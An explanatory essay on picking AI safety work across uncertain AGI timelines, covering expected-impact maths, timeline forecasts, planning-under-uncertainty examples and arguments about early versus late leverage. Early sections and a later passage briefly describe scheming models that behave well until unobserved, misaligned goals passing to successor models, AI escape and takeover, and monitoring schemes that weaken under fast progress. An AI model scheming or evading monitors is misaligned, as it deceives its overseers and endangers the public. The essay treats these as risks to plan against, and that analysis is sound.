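# Choosing AI safety work when the best bet pays off only in a minority of futures

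## What is a safety bet that pays off only in some futures?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. It includes technical research, engineering inside AI companies, and work on laws and treaties. People choosing a project do not know when the most dangerous systems will arrive, how hard those systems will be to control, or how much the companies and governments in charge will care about the danger. Each set of answers describes a different *future*, and a project that would help enormously in one future may be useless in another. Some people knowingly choose work that probably won't help, because it would do a great deal of good in the few futures where it succeeds.

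The catastrophe they mostly have in mind is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain lasting control of the world against human wishes. It could start with misalignment, a mismatch between what a system is trying to achieve and what its developers wanted. People can notice the mismatch and retrain systems while they are weak, but a system more capable than its overseers might behave well until it no longer had to, which researchers call scheming. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, said in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that a scheming model that helped design its successor could pass its goals on, so that one misaligned model compromised a whole line of increasingly powerful ones. Ord also fears that very fast progress would skip the kind of small accidents from which people learned to regulate cars and guns.

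*Transformative AI* means AI able to change civilisation, for example by taking over if misaligned or by doubling the pace of science. Ord treats its arrival as the deadline for working out how to make such systems safe (alignment).

A person's *timelines* are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. Suppose someone gives 20% to the next five years, 40% to the ten years after that, and 40% to some later time. Their median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, is about twelve years away. The median alone doesn't show that they also see a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

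A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a future or a claim. Someone who considers odds of three to one against rain fair has a credence of 25% in rain. To find an *expected value*, you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In Ord's example, a 1% chance of human extinction comes to roughly 80 million expected deaths, more than the Second World War caused, even though the most likely result by far is that nobody dies. You calculate a project's *expected impact* the same way, using the difference the project makes in each future.

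### The 2025 exchange

The idea that the best plan might fail in most futures came up in January 2025, in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The post describes four degrees of caution that an AI developer might show. The most careful developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of deployment. The second is reasonable but in a huge rush. The third is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. The fourth is in an existential war and is indifferent between AI takeover and defeat by its enemy.

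Shlegeris thought that too much planning assumed a responsible developer with a comfortable lead, so he imagined a company unwilling to do much about safety, where ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have perhaps 3% of the company's computing power and colleagues who will undo any measure that makes their own work harder. He thought the ten could still reduce the risk substantially.

Several readers doubted that the plan would work even in the future it was designed for. One argued that "approximately zero useful things" could be done without affecting everyone else's workflow, and that the ten people would probably get closer to 0.3% of the computing power. The same reader conceded that the ten might manage to monitor the company's internal use of AI after the fact.

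One commenter had less hope for the ambitious safety programme of a researcher known as davidad than for Shlegeris's weaker methods, which would burden companies less. The commenter wrote that only techniques a company deploys in time count. Someone agreed but said this didn't mean people should try to maximise their impact "in the mean timelines world", meaning the future in which AI arrives at the average expected date. They argued that plans differ hugely in how useful they could be, so the plan with the highest expected value might easily "only pay off in a minority of possible futures".

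The next reply came from someone who had argued for several years that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) would arrive between 2026 and 2028. Others had dismissed the concern and planned for the 2030s or later. The commenter thought people were neglecting early arrival because it is hard to think of plans for it, and named Redwood's recent work as the only exception.

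These remarks are more compatible than their tone suggests. A technique that comes too late does nothing, but the deadline differs between futures, so the demand for timely deployment cannot determine which future to aim at. The reply about minority futures is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to think that any particular long shot is worth taking, and someone could use it to excuse almost any pet project. The complaint about neglect shows how that might go wrong. If people tend to work on the futures that are easy to plan for, nobody prepares for the others, however likely they are.

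### How far apart the forecasts are

How much that neglect would matter depends on the chance of early arrival. Forecasters disagree widely about that chance, partly because they are forecasting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things people may mean by a timeline, including the building of a system with certain abilities, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone alive.

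The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the earliest, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds two more. A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could automate all white-collar work.

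Transformative AI in Ord's sense might come later than any of these. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate with no experience, who might need six months to 20 years to become competent at a senior job.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 years |
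| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028, down from late 2029 |
| Toby Ord, interviewed by Wiblin | July 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 years to more than 100 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
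| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% during 2027 |

An 80% range is one that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true date. Ord's is so wide that, as he says himself, it gives little idea of when to expect transformative AI. He could not rule out that it would arrive within nine months. The long tail of late dates also makes his mean date later than his median. Someone with Ord's timelines who planned for the mean date would be planning for a year by which they think transformative AI will probably have already arrived.

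The November forecasts mark a sudden change. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, then gave even odds to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Within three months METR, an independent AI evaluator, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Under their August model, even with Kokotajlo's settings, there was less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

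They projected the new figures forward in several ways. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028, while their full model, restricted to the cases that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. They published in a hurry and warned of possible errors in the modelling. They could not say with confidence why the earlier model had missed. They named METR's report as the largest single influence on their change of mind, though it has a wide margin of error. The forecast also assumes nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

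Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees potential for AI takeover within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028. Ord gave his figures in a July interview, before METR's estimate, so the timing may explain some of the difference between his figures and the November forecasts.

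METR has also measured AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Even a steady trend in time horizons is hard to convert into an arrival date. Ord points out that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI. Lifland and colleagues admit the same difficulty for the Automated Coder, which is partly why they looked for other methods.

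Company forecasts have the same definition problem. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI", matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* spells out what that prediction would require and explains why its author is sceptical.

### Planning across the spread

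Even people known for expecting AI soon spread their probability over many years. In early 2026, Kokotajlo assigned a 28% probability to AI becoming at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that, and 24% in later years. Someone who accepted those numbers but prepared only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would be ignoring 65% of their own probability. This mistake is *single-future planning*, which means choosing whatever does best in the most likely, median or average future and disregarding the rest.

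The autumn revisions make early futures more likely without removing the late ones. A 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 leaves the same range of probability for its coming later or never. Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, and also bad if it presumes that the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback. As a standard for everything that society does about AI, this seems right. Applied to each person's project separately, it would rule out a good deal of work that might be worth doing, including these four bets:

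- A slowdown agreed between the United States and China could give safety research more time, but only if both governments come to want one and can check that the other is complying.
- Long theoretical research might produce an alternative to current alignment methods, provided that transformative AI holds off long enough for anyone to finish and apply it.
- Human intelligence enhancement, for instance through genetic selection of embryos, might give the world people better able to solve alignment, but those people would first have to grow up.
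- Cheap measures for a careless developer, such as monitoring that ten employees could run by themselves, do most of their good where the company would otherwise do almost nothing about misalignment.

Not all of these bets need an unlikely future. Shlegeris thinks the careless developer is "scarily plausible", and he expects that if several companies deploy powerful AI at once, at least some will be that careless. The odds of the four bets are also linked, because a US–China slowdown would delay transformative AI and so give slow research and human enhancement a better chance of finishing in time.

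## How can the option that probably fails have the highest expected impact?

Expected impact lets you compare a US–China slowdown with a piece of monitoring software. The difference that a project makes in a given future has two parts: the amount by which it would reduce the risk of catastrophe there, and the *stakes*, meaning how much the world gains in that future by avoiding catastrophe. Written out in full, the sum is:

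expected impact = Σ P(f) × R(f) × S(f)

Here f is a future, P(f) is its probability, R(f) is the reduction in risk and S(f) is the stakes. Σ means "add up over every future". The probabilities must sum to 100%, so the list must include every possible future exactly once.

The research group Forethought uses the same factors in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), but also considers work that would make the future better if humanity avoids AI takeover, such as making coups harder. The expected value of that work is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. Some projects would also make takeover less likely. If a project raises the chance of avoiding takeover from p to p + a, and the value of a future without takeover from v to v + b, the total gain is av + pb + ab. The formula above covers only av, the gain from lower risk.

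### Three projects and three futures

Suppose transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2 years (the early future), a 45% chance of arriving in 6 years (the middle future) and a 25% chance of arriving in 25 years (the late future). Suppose also that the stakes are the same in all three, so you can compare options by how many basis points of risk they remove. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so removing ten would lower a 20% risk of takeover to 19.9%.

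Project A could be monitoring software that a careless company might install tomorrow. Project B could be an independent auditing body that takes several years to set up, and project C a new theory of alignment that takes well over a decade. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Early (30%) | Middle (45%) | Late (25%) | Expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5.05 |
| Project B | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4.60 |
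| Project C | 0 | 1 | 24 | 6.45 |

The sum for A is 0.30 × 10 + 0.45 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.05. For C it is 0 + 0.45 + 6.00 = 6.45, the highest of the three, and 93% of that comes from a future with a probability of only 25%. Someone who chooses C therefore has a 75% chance of spending years on work that achieves next to nothing. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says that people anticipate feeling like a "chump" when events overtake their project, but that the feeling doesn't show they chose wrongly.

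If you plan for a single date instead, you will choose B, which has the lowest expected impact of the three projects. B is the best project in the middle future, and you would plan for that future whether you used the mode, the median or the mean. The middle future is the most likely one. It also contains the median, because the early future has a 30% probability and the early and middle futures together have 75%. The mean arrival date is 0.30 × 2 + 0.45 × 6 + 0.25 × 25 = 9.55 years, which matches none of the futures but is closest to the middle one.

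The agreement between the three methods is less reassuring than it seems, because they agree only about the date. You can't work out from the date alone how much the projects would achieve on other dates.

### Why the average future misleads

*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) uses the Red River flood of 1997 to show how planning around an average can fail. The US Weather Service forecast that the river would crest at 49 feet, and officials in Grand Forks, North Dakota, planned around that figure, which was an average. The river rose above 50 feet and broke through the dikes, driving 50,000 people from their homes and doing $2 billion of damage. Water just below the top of a dike does little harm, but slightly higher water can flood a city, so the average damage across possible crests can be much higher than the damage at the average crest.

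Mathematicians know the general principle as Jensen's inequality. As Savage (2026) explains in *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, when a result depends on an uncertain quantity in a nonlinear way, its average isn't the result you get by plugging in the average quantity. If the graph of the function curves upwards like a bowl (a convex function), the average result is at least as high as the result at the average input:

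E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X])

E[ ] is the probability-weighted average, X is the uncertain input and f is the function. If f is concave (its graph curves the other way), the inequality reverses.

In the example, X is the arrival date and f(X) is a project's risk reduction. If we plot each project's three values and join them with straight lines, the mean date of 9.55 years gives 3.4 basis points for A, 7.3 for B and 5.3 for C. The true averages are 5.05, 4.60 and 6.45. The mean date understates A and C because their lines are convex, with A doing most of its good if arrival is early and C if it is late. It greatly overstates B because B's line is concave, with its peak at six years.

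The most likely date can mislead just as badly. In Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for expert-level AI, which Ord discusses in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. Ord thinks the median, here 2030, is often the better number to give, but it also doesn't show how wide the forecast was. Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25.

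Operations research, the mathematics of planning, has a well-developed literature on this mistake. *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* (Higle and Wallace, 2003) works through the case of a furniture company that must decide what to make before it knows what customers will buy. A desk costs $42.40 to make and sells for $60, and a table costs $27.80 and sells for $40. Demand has a 30% chance of being low (50 desks and 20 tables), a 40% chance of being medium (150 and 110) and a 30% chance of being high (250 and 250), so it averages 150 desks and 125 tables. A company that made exactly those numbers would earn a profit of $4,165 if demand matched the average.

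The plan would earn its forecast profit only if demand were high. With medium demand it would make $3,565, and with low demand it would lose $6,035, because it would spend $9,835 on furniture and sell only $3,800 worth. On average it would earn $865, about a fifth of the forecast. Making 50 desks and 110 tables earns the most on average, $1,142, even though it isn't the best plan for low, medium, high or average demand.

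Planners commonly guard against a bad guess by checking whether the plan would still be the right one if the guess were somewhat wrong, a safeguard Wallace (2000) describes in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. The furniture company would pass this check, since "make all the desks and tables you can sell, and no chairs" is the right policy at every level of demand, but it would still lose thousands of dollars if it made too many desks and tables. Similarly, B might remain the best project for any arrival date between, say, four and nine years from now, but you still wouldn't know what B would achieve if AI arrived in two.

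You can measure how much you lose by planning for a single future. Birge (1982), in *The value of the stochastic solution*, compares the best plan over all possible outcomes with the plan you get by replacing every uncertain quantity with its average. For the furniture company, the difference is $277. In the AI example, it is 6.45 − 4.60 = 1.85 basis points, or 40% of B's expected impact.

### When the stakes differ too

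Equal stakes kept the example simple, but a project may happen to reduce risk most where there is least to gain. The effect of this on expected impact follows from a standard identity:

E[RS] = E[R] × E[S] + Cov(R, S)

The covariance between risk reduction and stakes, Cov(R, S), is positive when a project reduces risk most in the futures where the stakes are high, and negative when it reduces risk most where the stakes are low. If you multiply a project's average risk reduction by the average stakes, you leave this term out.

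The difference in stakes between futures can be large enough to change the ranking. Forethought published two contributors' rough estimates of the stakes if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Mia's figures were 0.21, 0.27 and 0.14, and Will's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, on a scale where 1 means the world is certain to reach a near-best future if it avoids takeover. These dates don't exactly match the three futures in the example, but they are close enough to illustrate the effect.

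| | Equal stakes | Mia's stakes | Will's stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 5.05 | 1.15 | 0.265 |
| Project B | 4.60 | 1.11 | 0.288 |
| Project C | 6.45 | 0.96 | 0.289 |

On Mia's figures C falls from first place to last and A comes first. On Will's figures C is ahead of B by less than half a percent. (Only the order within each column matters, since the columns use different scales.)

C lost its lead because of the covariance term in the identity. C's average risk reduction is 6.45 and the average of Mia's stakes is about 0.22, which gives a product of 1.42. The true figure is 0.96, so the covariance is −0.45. It is negative because C does nearly all its good in the future where Mia thinks the least is at stake. The covariances for A and B are slightly positive. If Mia and Will had thought late futures the most valuable, the covariance would have increased C's lead.

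Forethought warns that its contributors might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so their ranking is no reason to drop C. But it does show that a project could remove the most risk on average without doing the most good on average.

### When planning for one future is good enough

Planning for a single future sometimes gives the right answer with much less work. The easiest case is when one project is at least as good as its rivals in every future, because you can then choose it without estimating any probabilities.

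Planning around the mean date also works if each year of delay changes a project's value by the same amount. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare makes this point about engineering projects and adds that real systems are almost never linear, partly because people build capacity in steps. *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs* (Birge, 1979) identifies conditions under which planning with averages is enough for certain problems with sequential decisions. The value of AI safety projects seems unlikely to change linearly with the date, because a theory that is one year from completion when transformative AI arrives may be worth little more than one that is five years away.

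Finally, an option can have the highest expected impact because the future it suits is likely enough. B would have the highest if the middle future's probability were above about 57% and the early and late futures shared the rest in the same proportions as before. At 45%, B has the lowest. So besides knowing which future is most likely, you have to know by how much, and what the alternatives would achieve in the other futures.

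### How much better a long shot has to be

Compare a safe project that reduces risk by g in every future with a long shot that reduces it by G with probability p and otherwise does nothing. If the stakes are equal, the long shot has the higher expected impact when pG > g, or

G > g / p

To have a higher expected impact than a bet that works in every future, a bet that works with probability p must do more than 1/p times as much good when it works. With a 25% chance it must do more than four times as much, and with a 1% chance more than a hundred times. This standard is hard to meet for extreme long shots but quite easy for moderate ones. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord considers a five-year project that loses 20% or even 50% of its expected value because AI might arrive first. It would need to be only a little more than 1.25 or 2 times as good as a project without that problem. Ord thinks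 the best slow projects might have 10 or 100 times the impact.

When the rival option's impact also varies between futures, as A's does, you have to compare totals. With the probabilities unchanged, C stays ahead of A as long as it would remove more than 18.4 basis points in the late future. If you instead keep the estimate of 24 basis points, C stays ahead as long as the late future has a probability above about 20%. Neither margin is large for estimates of this kind.

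The probability p accounts for two ways a project can fail. The future it needs may not happen, or the work may fail even if that future does happen. So p is the probability of the future multiplied by the probability of success within it. C's 24 basis points would normally already be an average over the theory's success and failure if AI arrives late. For example, the theory might have a 10% chance of working in that future, and remove 240 basis points if it works. The chance of getting both the late future and a working theory is then 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%, and 2.5% of 240 is 6, the same contribution as before.

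The figure of 24 for C's late contribution already includes a 90% discount for the chance that the theory doesn't work. Entering 240 in the table would leave out that discount and overstate the contribution tenfold, while cutting 24 by another 90% for difficulty would count the same doubt twice.

The two ways of failing also require different evidence. A researcher can use forecasts of AI progress to judge how likely the late future is, and the record of similar research to judge whether the theory would work there. The readers who doubted that ten cautious employees could achieve much inside a careless company were questioning the chance of success within that future, so evidence that careless companies are likely wouldn't have answered their objection. A researcher can also improve the chance of success, for instance by finding better collaborators, but usually can't do much about when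 AI arrives.

None of the projects considered so far could do harm. Some work does harm if the wrong future comes about, and its entry in the table for that future should be negative. For example, Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that people who warn loudly about a particular early date may have less influence if AI arrives late, because nobody listens to them once the date has passed. He expects some of this in 2027, because many outlets reported *AI 2027* as a sharp prediction when it was meant as an illustration. If project A included publicity of that kind, and its effect in the late future changed from 1 basis point of benefit to more than 0.8 basis points of harm, A would have a lower expected impact than B.

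Harm matters most for the longest shots, because it happens in the likely futures. If a bet does harm h whenever it fails to do good, it beats the safe project only when

pG − (1 − p)h > g

At p = 5%, each unit of harm done if the bet fails has to be offset by 19 units of benefit if it succeeds. A proposal that does no harm when it fails is therefore very different from one that does slight harm. Time taken away from other projects shouldn't count as harm, because you already account for it when you compare the project's total with those of its rivals.

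### Trying it on a career choice

Ryan Kidd proposed a simple version of this calculation for people entering the field. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023), which he wrote in half an hour after a few hours' thought, he worried that newcomers who came to believe in early AGI were dropping everything for urgent work that they didn't yet have the skills to do. He suggested four steps:

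1. Write down your credences for AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write down the plan you would follow if you were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the probability of catastrophe.
4. Work towards the plan with the highest impact after weighting by your credence in its date.

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and "~" means "roughly". The exercise is much better than planning for the median date, because a plan for 2042 can have the highest expected impact even if 2042 is an unlikely date.

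The steps give A a score of 0.30 × 10 = 3.0, B a score of 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 and C a score of 0.25 × 24 = 6.0. They correctly rank C first, but they wrongly rank B above A, whose expected impact is 5.05 compared with B's 4.60. This happens because the steps count each project's impact only in the future it was designed for, which leaves out 2.05 basis points for A but only 1.0 for B. A person who couldn't do C, perhaps for lack of mathematics, would therefore choose B when A is better. Estimating all nine entries in the table instead of three corrects the error.

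Starting from the best plan for each date can also miss the best plan overall, which may not be the best for any single date, as with the furniture company's 50 desks and 110 tables. Suppose a project D removed 6 basis points in the early future, 6 in the middle one and 10 in the late one. In each future, at least one of A, B and C would beat it, so it would never appear in Kidd's second step, even though its expected impact of 7.0 is higher than any of theirs.

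Kidd does suggest blending elements of the three plans, and says people might set a minimum impact they want to have if AGI arrives in 2027. But he offers the blend mainly to risk-averse people. D is also the right choice for someone who cares only about expected impact.

Several commenters pointed out that people can change course. One suggested scoring policies, such as following one strategy until 2027 and adopting another if AGI hasn't arrived, instead of plans. Suppose A takes only two years, and a researcher could then begin C if transformative AI hasn't arrived. The delay might cut C's effect in the late future from 24 basis points to 20 and eliminate its effect in the middle one. The policy would then remove 10, 4 and 21 basis points in the three futures, since A's 1 basis point in the late future adds to C's 20, for an expected impact of 10.05. It would beat C alone unless the delay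 cut C's late effect below 5.6 basis points.

Higle and Wallace find the same advantage in delaying a decision. If the furniture company has to buy its wood and labour in advance but can decide what to make after it learns the demand, its expected profit rises from $1,142 to $1,730. It buys more material than before and, if demand is low, uses the surplus to make chairs. Each chair sells for 60 cents less than its full cost, but by then the company has already paid for the materials. A company planning for any single level of demand would not have planned to make chairs.

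Another commenter pointed out that Kidd's second step leaves out the value of learning. If you imagine being certain when AI will arrive, you have no reason to choose work that would teach you more about that date or about what you are good at. Learning these things is useful only because you are uncertain, and it determines how good your estimates will be when you next revise the plan.

A commenter with a median timeline of about 15 years applied a rule of thumb that says to spend roughly the first 37% of the available time exploring options. That gave five or six years, although the commenter admitted that the answer depended on whether earlier jobs and a degree counted as exploration. Treating the median as the available time again means planning for a single future, and it ignores the 50% chance that time runs out sooner.

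The choice of dates also matters. Someone who put most of their probability within five years objected that Kidd's dates would mislead them, and Kidd replied that people should feel free to choose others. As of December 2026, his earliest date is less than a month away, so anyone trying the exercise now would need new dates, each representing a span of years.

The expected impacts of two plans can also be too close to settle the choice. One commenter imagined someone who could have eight times as much impact if AGI arrived late but thought early arrival seven times as likely. Planning for late arrival then has about 14% more expected impact. The commenter thought that working for years as if AGI would arrive late, while believing it probably wouldn't, would cause a lot of cognitive dissonance and might do more harm than good. That seems a fair reason to choose the early plan when the difference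 is only 14%, though it would be a poor reason to give up a tenfold advantage.

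## Does effort do more good if AI arrives early or late?

The figures for projects A, B and C were illustrative. Estimating real figures requires a view on *leverage*, which is how much good one more year of work or one more million dollars does if a given future comes about. In the formula for expected impact, leverage is R(f) × S(f) for that extra effort. It is separate from P(f), the probability of the future, so someone who thinks AI is unlikely to arrive early may still aim their work at that future because a year of work would achieve more there.

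Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that people have argued much more about when AI will arrive than about which arrival dates would let effort do the most good. Delaney lists four reasons to aim at early arrival and five to aim at late arrival. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar case for aiming at early arrival in a reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*.

### Reasons to aim at early arrival

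If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, few people will have had time to work on its safety, so each of them will make up a larger share of the effort. How much larger depends on how quickly others join. A common way to model diminishing returns is to assume that risk falls by a fixed amount each time total effort doubles. One person's contribution is then inversely proportional to everyone else's effort. Forethought estimates that effective altruism, a movement to which many people in AI safety belong, has grown by 10–25% a year. If effort on AI safety grew at those rates, it would triple in 5 to 12 years, and an extra researcher would then achieve a third as much as one does now.

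The usual reply is that growth also gives people more to work with, because money earns returns and researchers train other researchers. But a researcher has about the same number of working hours a year whenever AI arrives, so growth in the field only reduces what those hours achieve. A donor whose investments grow as fast as the field keeps the same share of the total, and on the same assumption does as much good in a late future as in an early one. Neglect is therefore a much better reason for researchers than for donors to focus on futures where AI arrives early.

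Early futures are also easier to predict. If AI arrives soon, people probably already know which companies will build it, roughly which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge. Ord's *Broad Timelines* shows how much could change in nine years. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote it, and by 2035 a burst bubble might have removed today's leading companies, US export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, and China might have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips.

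But unpredictability mainly hurts work that depends on the details. A plan for monitoring one company's systems may be worthless by 2035, while a well-trained researcher or a respected institute could adapt. A changed world can also make new things possible. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord says that starting a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless with only two years left, but could be the most important project of all with ten.

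Greenblatt also argues that early arrival is riskier, and that most work has more leverage where the risk is higher. Delaney makes the related point that if you think the overall risk is fairly low, much of it probably comes from unusually early arrival. Suppose the early, middle and late futures from the earlier example, which have probabilities of 30%, 45% and 25%, carry takeover risks of 40%, 15% and 5%. The total risk is then 12 + 6.75 + 1.25 = 20%, and 60% of it comes from the early future. The argument has little force for a pessimist who puts the risks at 95%, 90% and 85%, because only 32% of the total would then come from the early future, barely more than its 30% probability.

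Even for an optimist, a larger risk isn't always easier to reduce. Forethought expects early arrival to bring faster progress once AI automates AI research. That makes takeover more likely, but it also weakens methods that use older, trusted models to monitor newer ones, because the gap between them would widen too quickly. Forethought also says early arrival might be safer in one way, because today's models learn from human writing and so understand human values quite well, while developers may have moved to a less favorable design by 2045. On balance, it still thinks the risk is higher if AI arrives early.

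The last major argument is that work aimed at early arrival often stays useful if AI comes late. Greenblatt expects such work to transfer well to later futures and do little harm there, and thinks work aimed at late arrival transfers less well in practice. Delaney adds that people who wrongly plan for early arrival have time to change plans, whereas people who wrongly plan for late arrival may not. Forethought agrees that researchers working on urgent problems also build a community that could later turn to other problems.

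There are exceptions in both directions. Building a movement takes years and can't be rushed at the end. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* suggests that even an unfinished research programme could help future AI researchers choose what to work on. One reader of Greenblatt's reply doubted that planning for early AI does so little harm, since AI companies have used the prospect of early arrival to justify building more capable systems themselves.

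Project A's expected impact already includes what it would do in the middle and late futures, so adding a bonus for being useful in several futures would count the same benefit twice.

Greenblatt's remaining argument is that people work better on a danger that feels concrete and close, partly because they are then less prone to certain biases. That may be true, but he offers it as an expectation and doesn't say how large the benefit is.

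### Reasons to aim at late arrival

If AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, the world gets 8 to 18 more years of science and philosophy first, perhaps with help from AI at about today's level. Forethought thinks this could reveal much better ways to help. People have only recently begun to analyse some dangers in depth, such as coups carried out with AI, so the best responses may not exist yet.

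But everyone else would also learn more in those years. Governments would have had longer to notice the danger and spend money on reducing it, and might solve the problem without the people who are worried now. Those people might also have less influence. Many of them currently work at or with the leading AI companies, and Forethought expects this access to shrink if governments take over AI development, and to shrink further if its centre moves to China.

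Career growth is a stronger reason to focus on futures where AI arrives late, but only for some people. Many people in AI safety are young, and Delaney expects them to have far more influence after another decade. Forethought gives the example of politicians who use state or junior national offices as stepping stones. But someone who already holds a senior job at an AI company may be close to their peak influence. Delaney therefore thinks people already at leading developers or in key government jobs should focus on earlier arrival than high-school students should, even if they all agree on when AI will arrive.

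Politics could also make effort do more good if AI arrives late. Delaney suggests that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety rules may do better to plan for a later government. Some international agreements may also need many steps completed in order. Ord expects that if progress is gradual, the danger will become visible in existing systems and political leaders will take it more seriously.

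But a later government might be no more receptive. Ord himself says it is very hard to know which party will hold power in the mid-2030s or what state America will be in. The argument is strongest for someone with a specific reason to think the present government is worse than usual, and much weaker for someone who only has a general hope that politics will settle down.

Delaney also gives two reasons that depend on what success would look like. A pessimist might aim at late arrival because survival is likelier in that case, though this raises separate problems. And if most of the value lies in the very best futures, people may need more time to reach them. On balance, Delaney thinks the reasons for aiming early are a bit stronger, and suggests perhaps focusing on the 30th percentile, the date by which you think there is a 30% chance of AI having arrived. Delaney calls this very simplistic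 and says that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across every arrival date.

### Putting numbers on leverage

Trevor Levin tries to do that weighing in *Timelines to what* (2026), a post for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. He starts by replacing the arrival date with *decision importance*, the share of the most important decisions about AI that people will make in each period. People have probably made some of these decisions already, and would make others, such as how to use transformative AI's abilities, after it arrives. Decision importance can therefore come much later than a technical milestone. Greenblatt forecasts a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028, but in conversation with Levin he endorsed putting only about 15% of decision importance before 2029.

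Levin then multiplies each period's importance by an estimate of leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%. He calls this a DIAL distribution, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". The last two columns show the results with early and late multipliers closer to 1.

| Period | Importance | Levin's multiplier | Product | Levin's result | Milder multiplier | Milder result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
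| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 2 | 32% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 1 | 26% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 1 | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 1/2 | 21% |

The period before 2029 has the lowest importance of the four, but it gets the most weight with Levin's multipliers. It still comes first with the milder multipliers, though by much less.

These results also give a rough check on Delaney's suggestion. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the median of the leverage-adjusted weight falls at about the 22nd percentile of unadjusted importance, or about the 32nd with the milder multipliers. Delaney's 30th percentile is close to the latter, although it refers to arrival dates rather than decisions.

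Levin applies the method to someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. He assumes the degree would make them 40% more effective in each later year until 2036, and would make no difference after that. Their impact per year otherwise stays the same.

Suppose they planned for a median arrival date at the end of 2033. Starting work immediately would give them seven years, and taking the degree would give them five years at 1.4 times the impact, which is equivalent to seven, so the two options would tie. Weighting by decision importance favours the degree, but adding leverage favours starting immediately. Each score in the table is the importance of the periods in which the person works, adjusted for leverage and for the degree.

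| Weighting | Start work now | Take the degree | Boost at which the degree breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance only | 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 | 1.4 × 45 = 63 | 33% |
| Early multiplier of 3 | 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 | 1.4 × 45 = 63 | 100% |
| Early multiplier of 2 | 30 + 25 + 20 = 75 | 1.4 × 45 = 63 | 67% |

Starting work is better whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, so it hardly matters whether the multiplier is exactly 3. The assumption of constant impact matters more, because new employees usually have less influence than experienced ones. Even so, with a multiplier of 3, the degree would be better only if the first two years at work were less than 40% as effective as the later ones.

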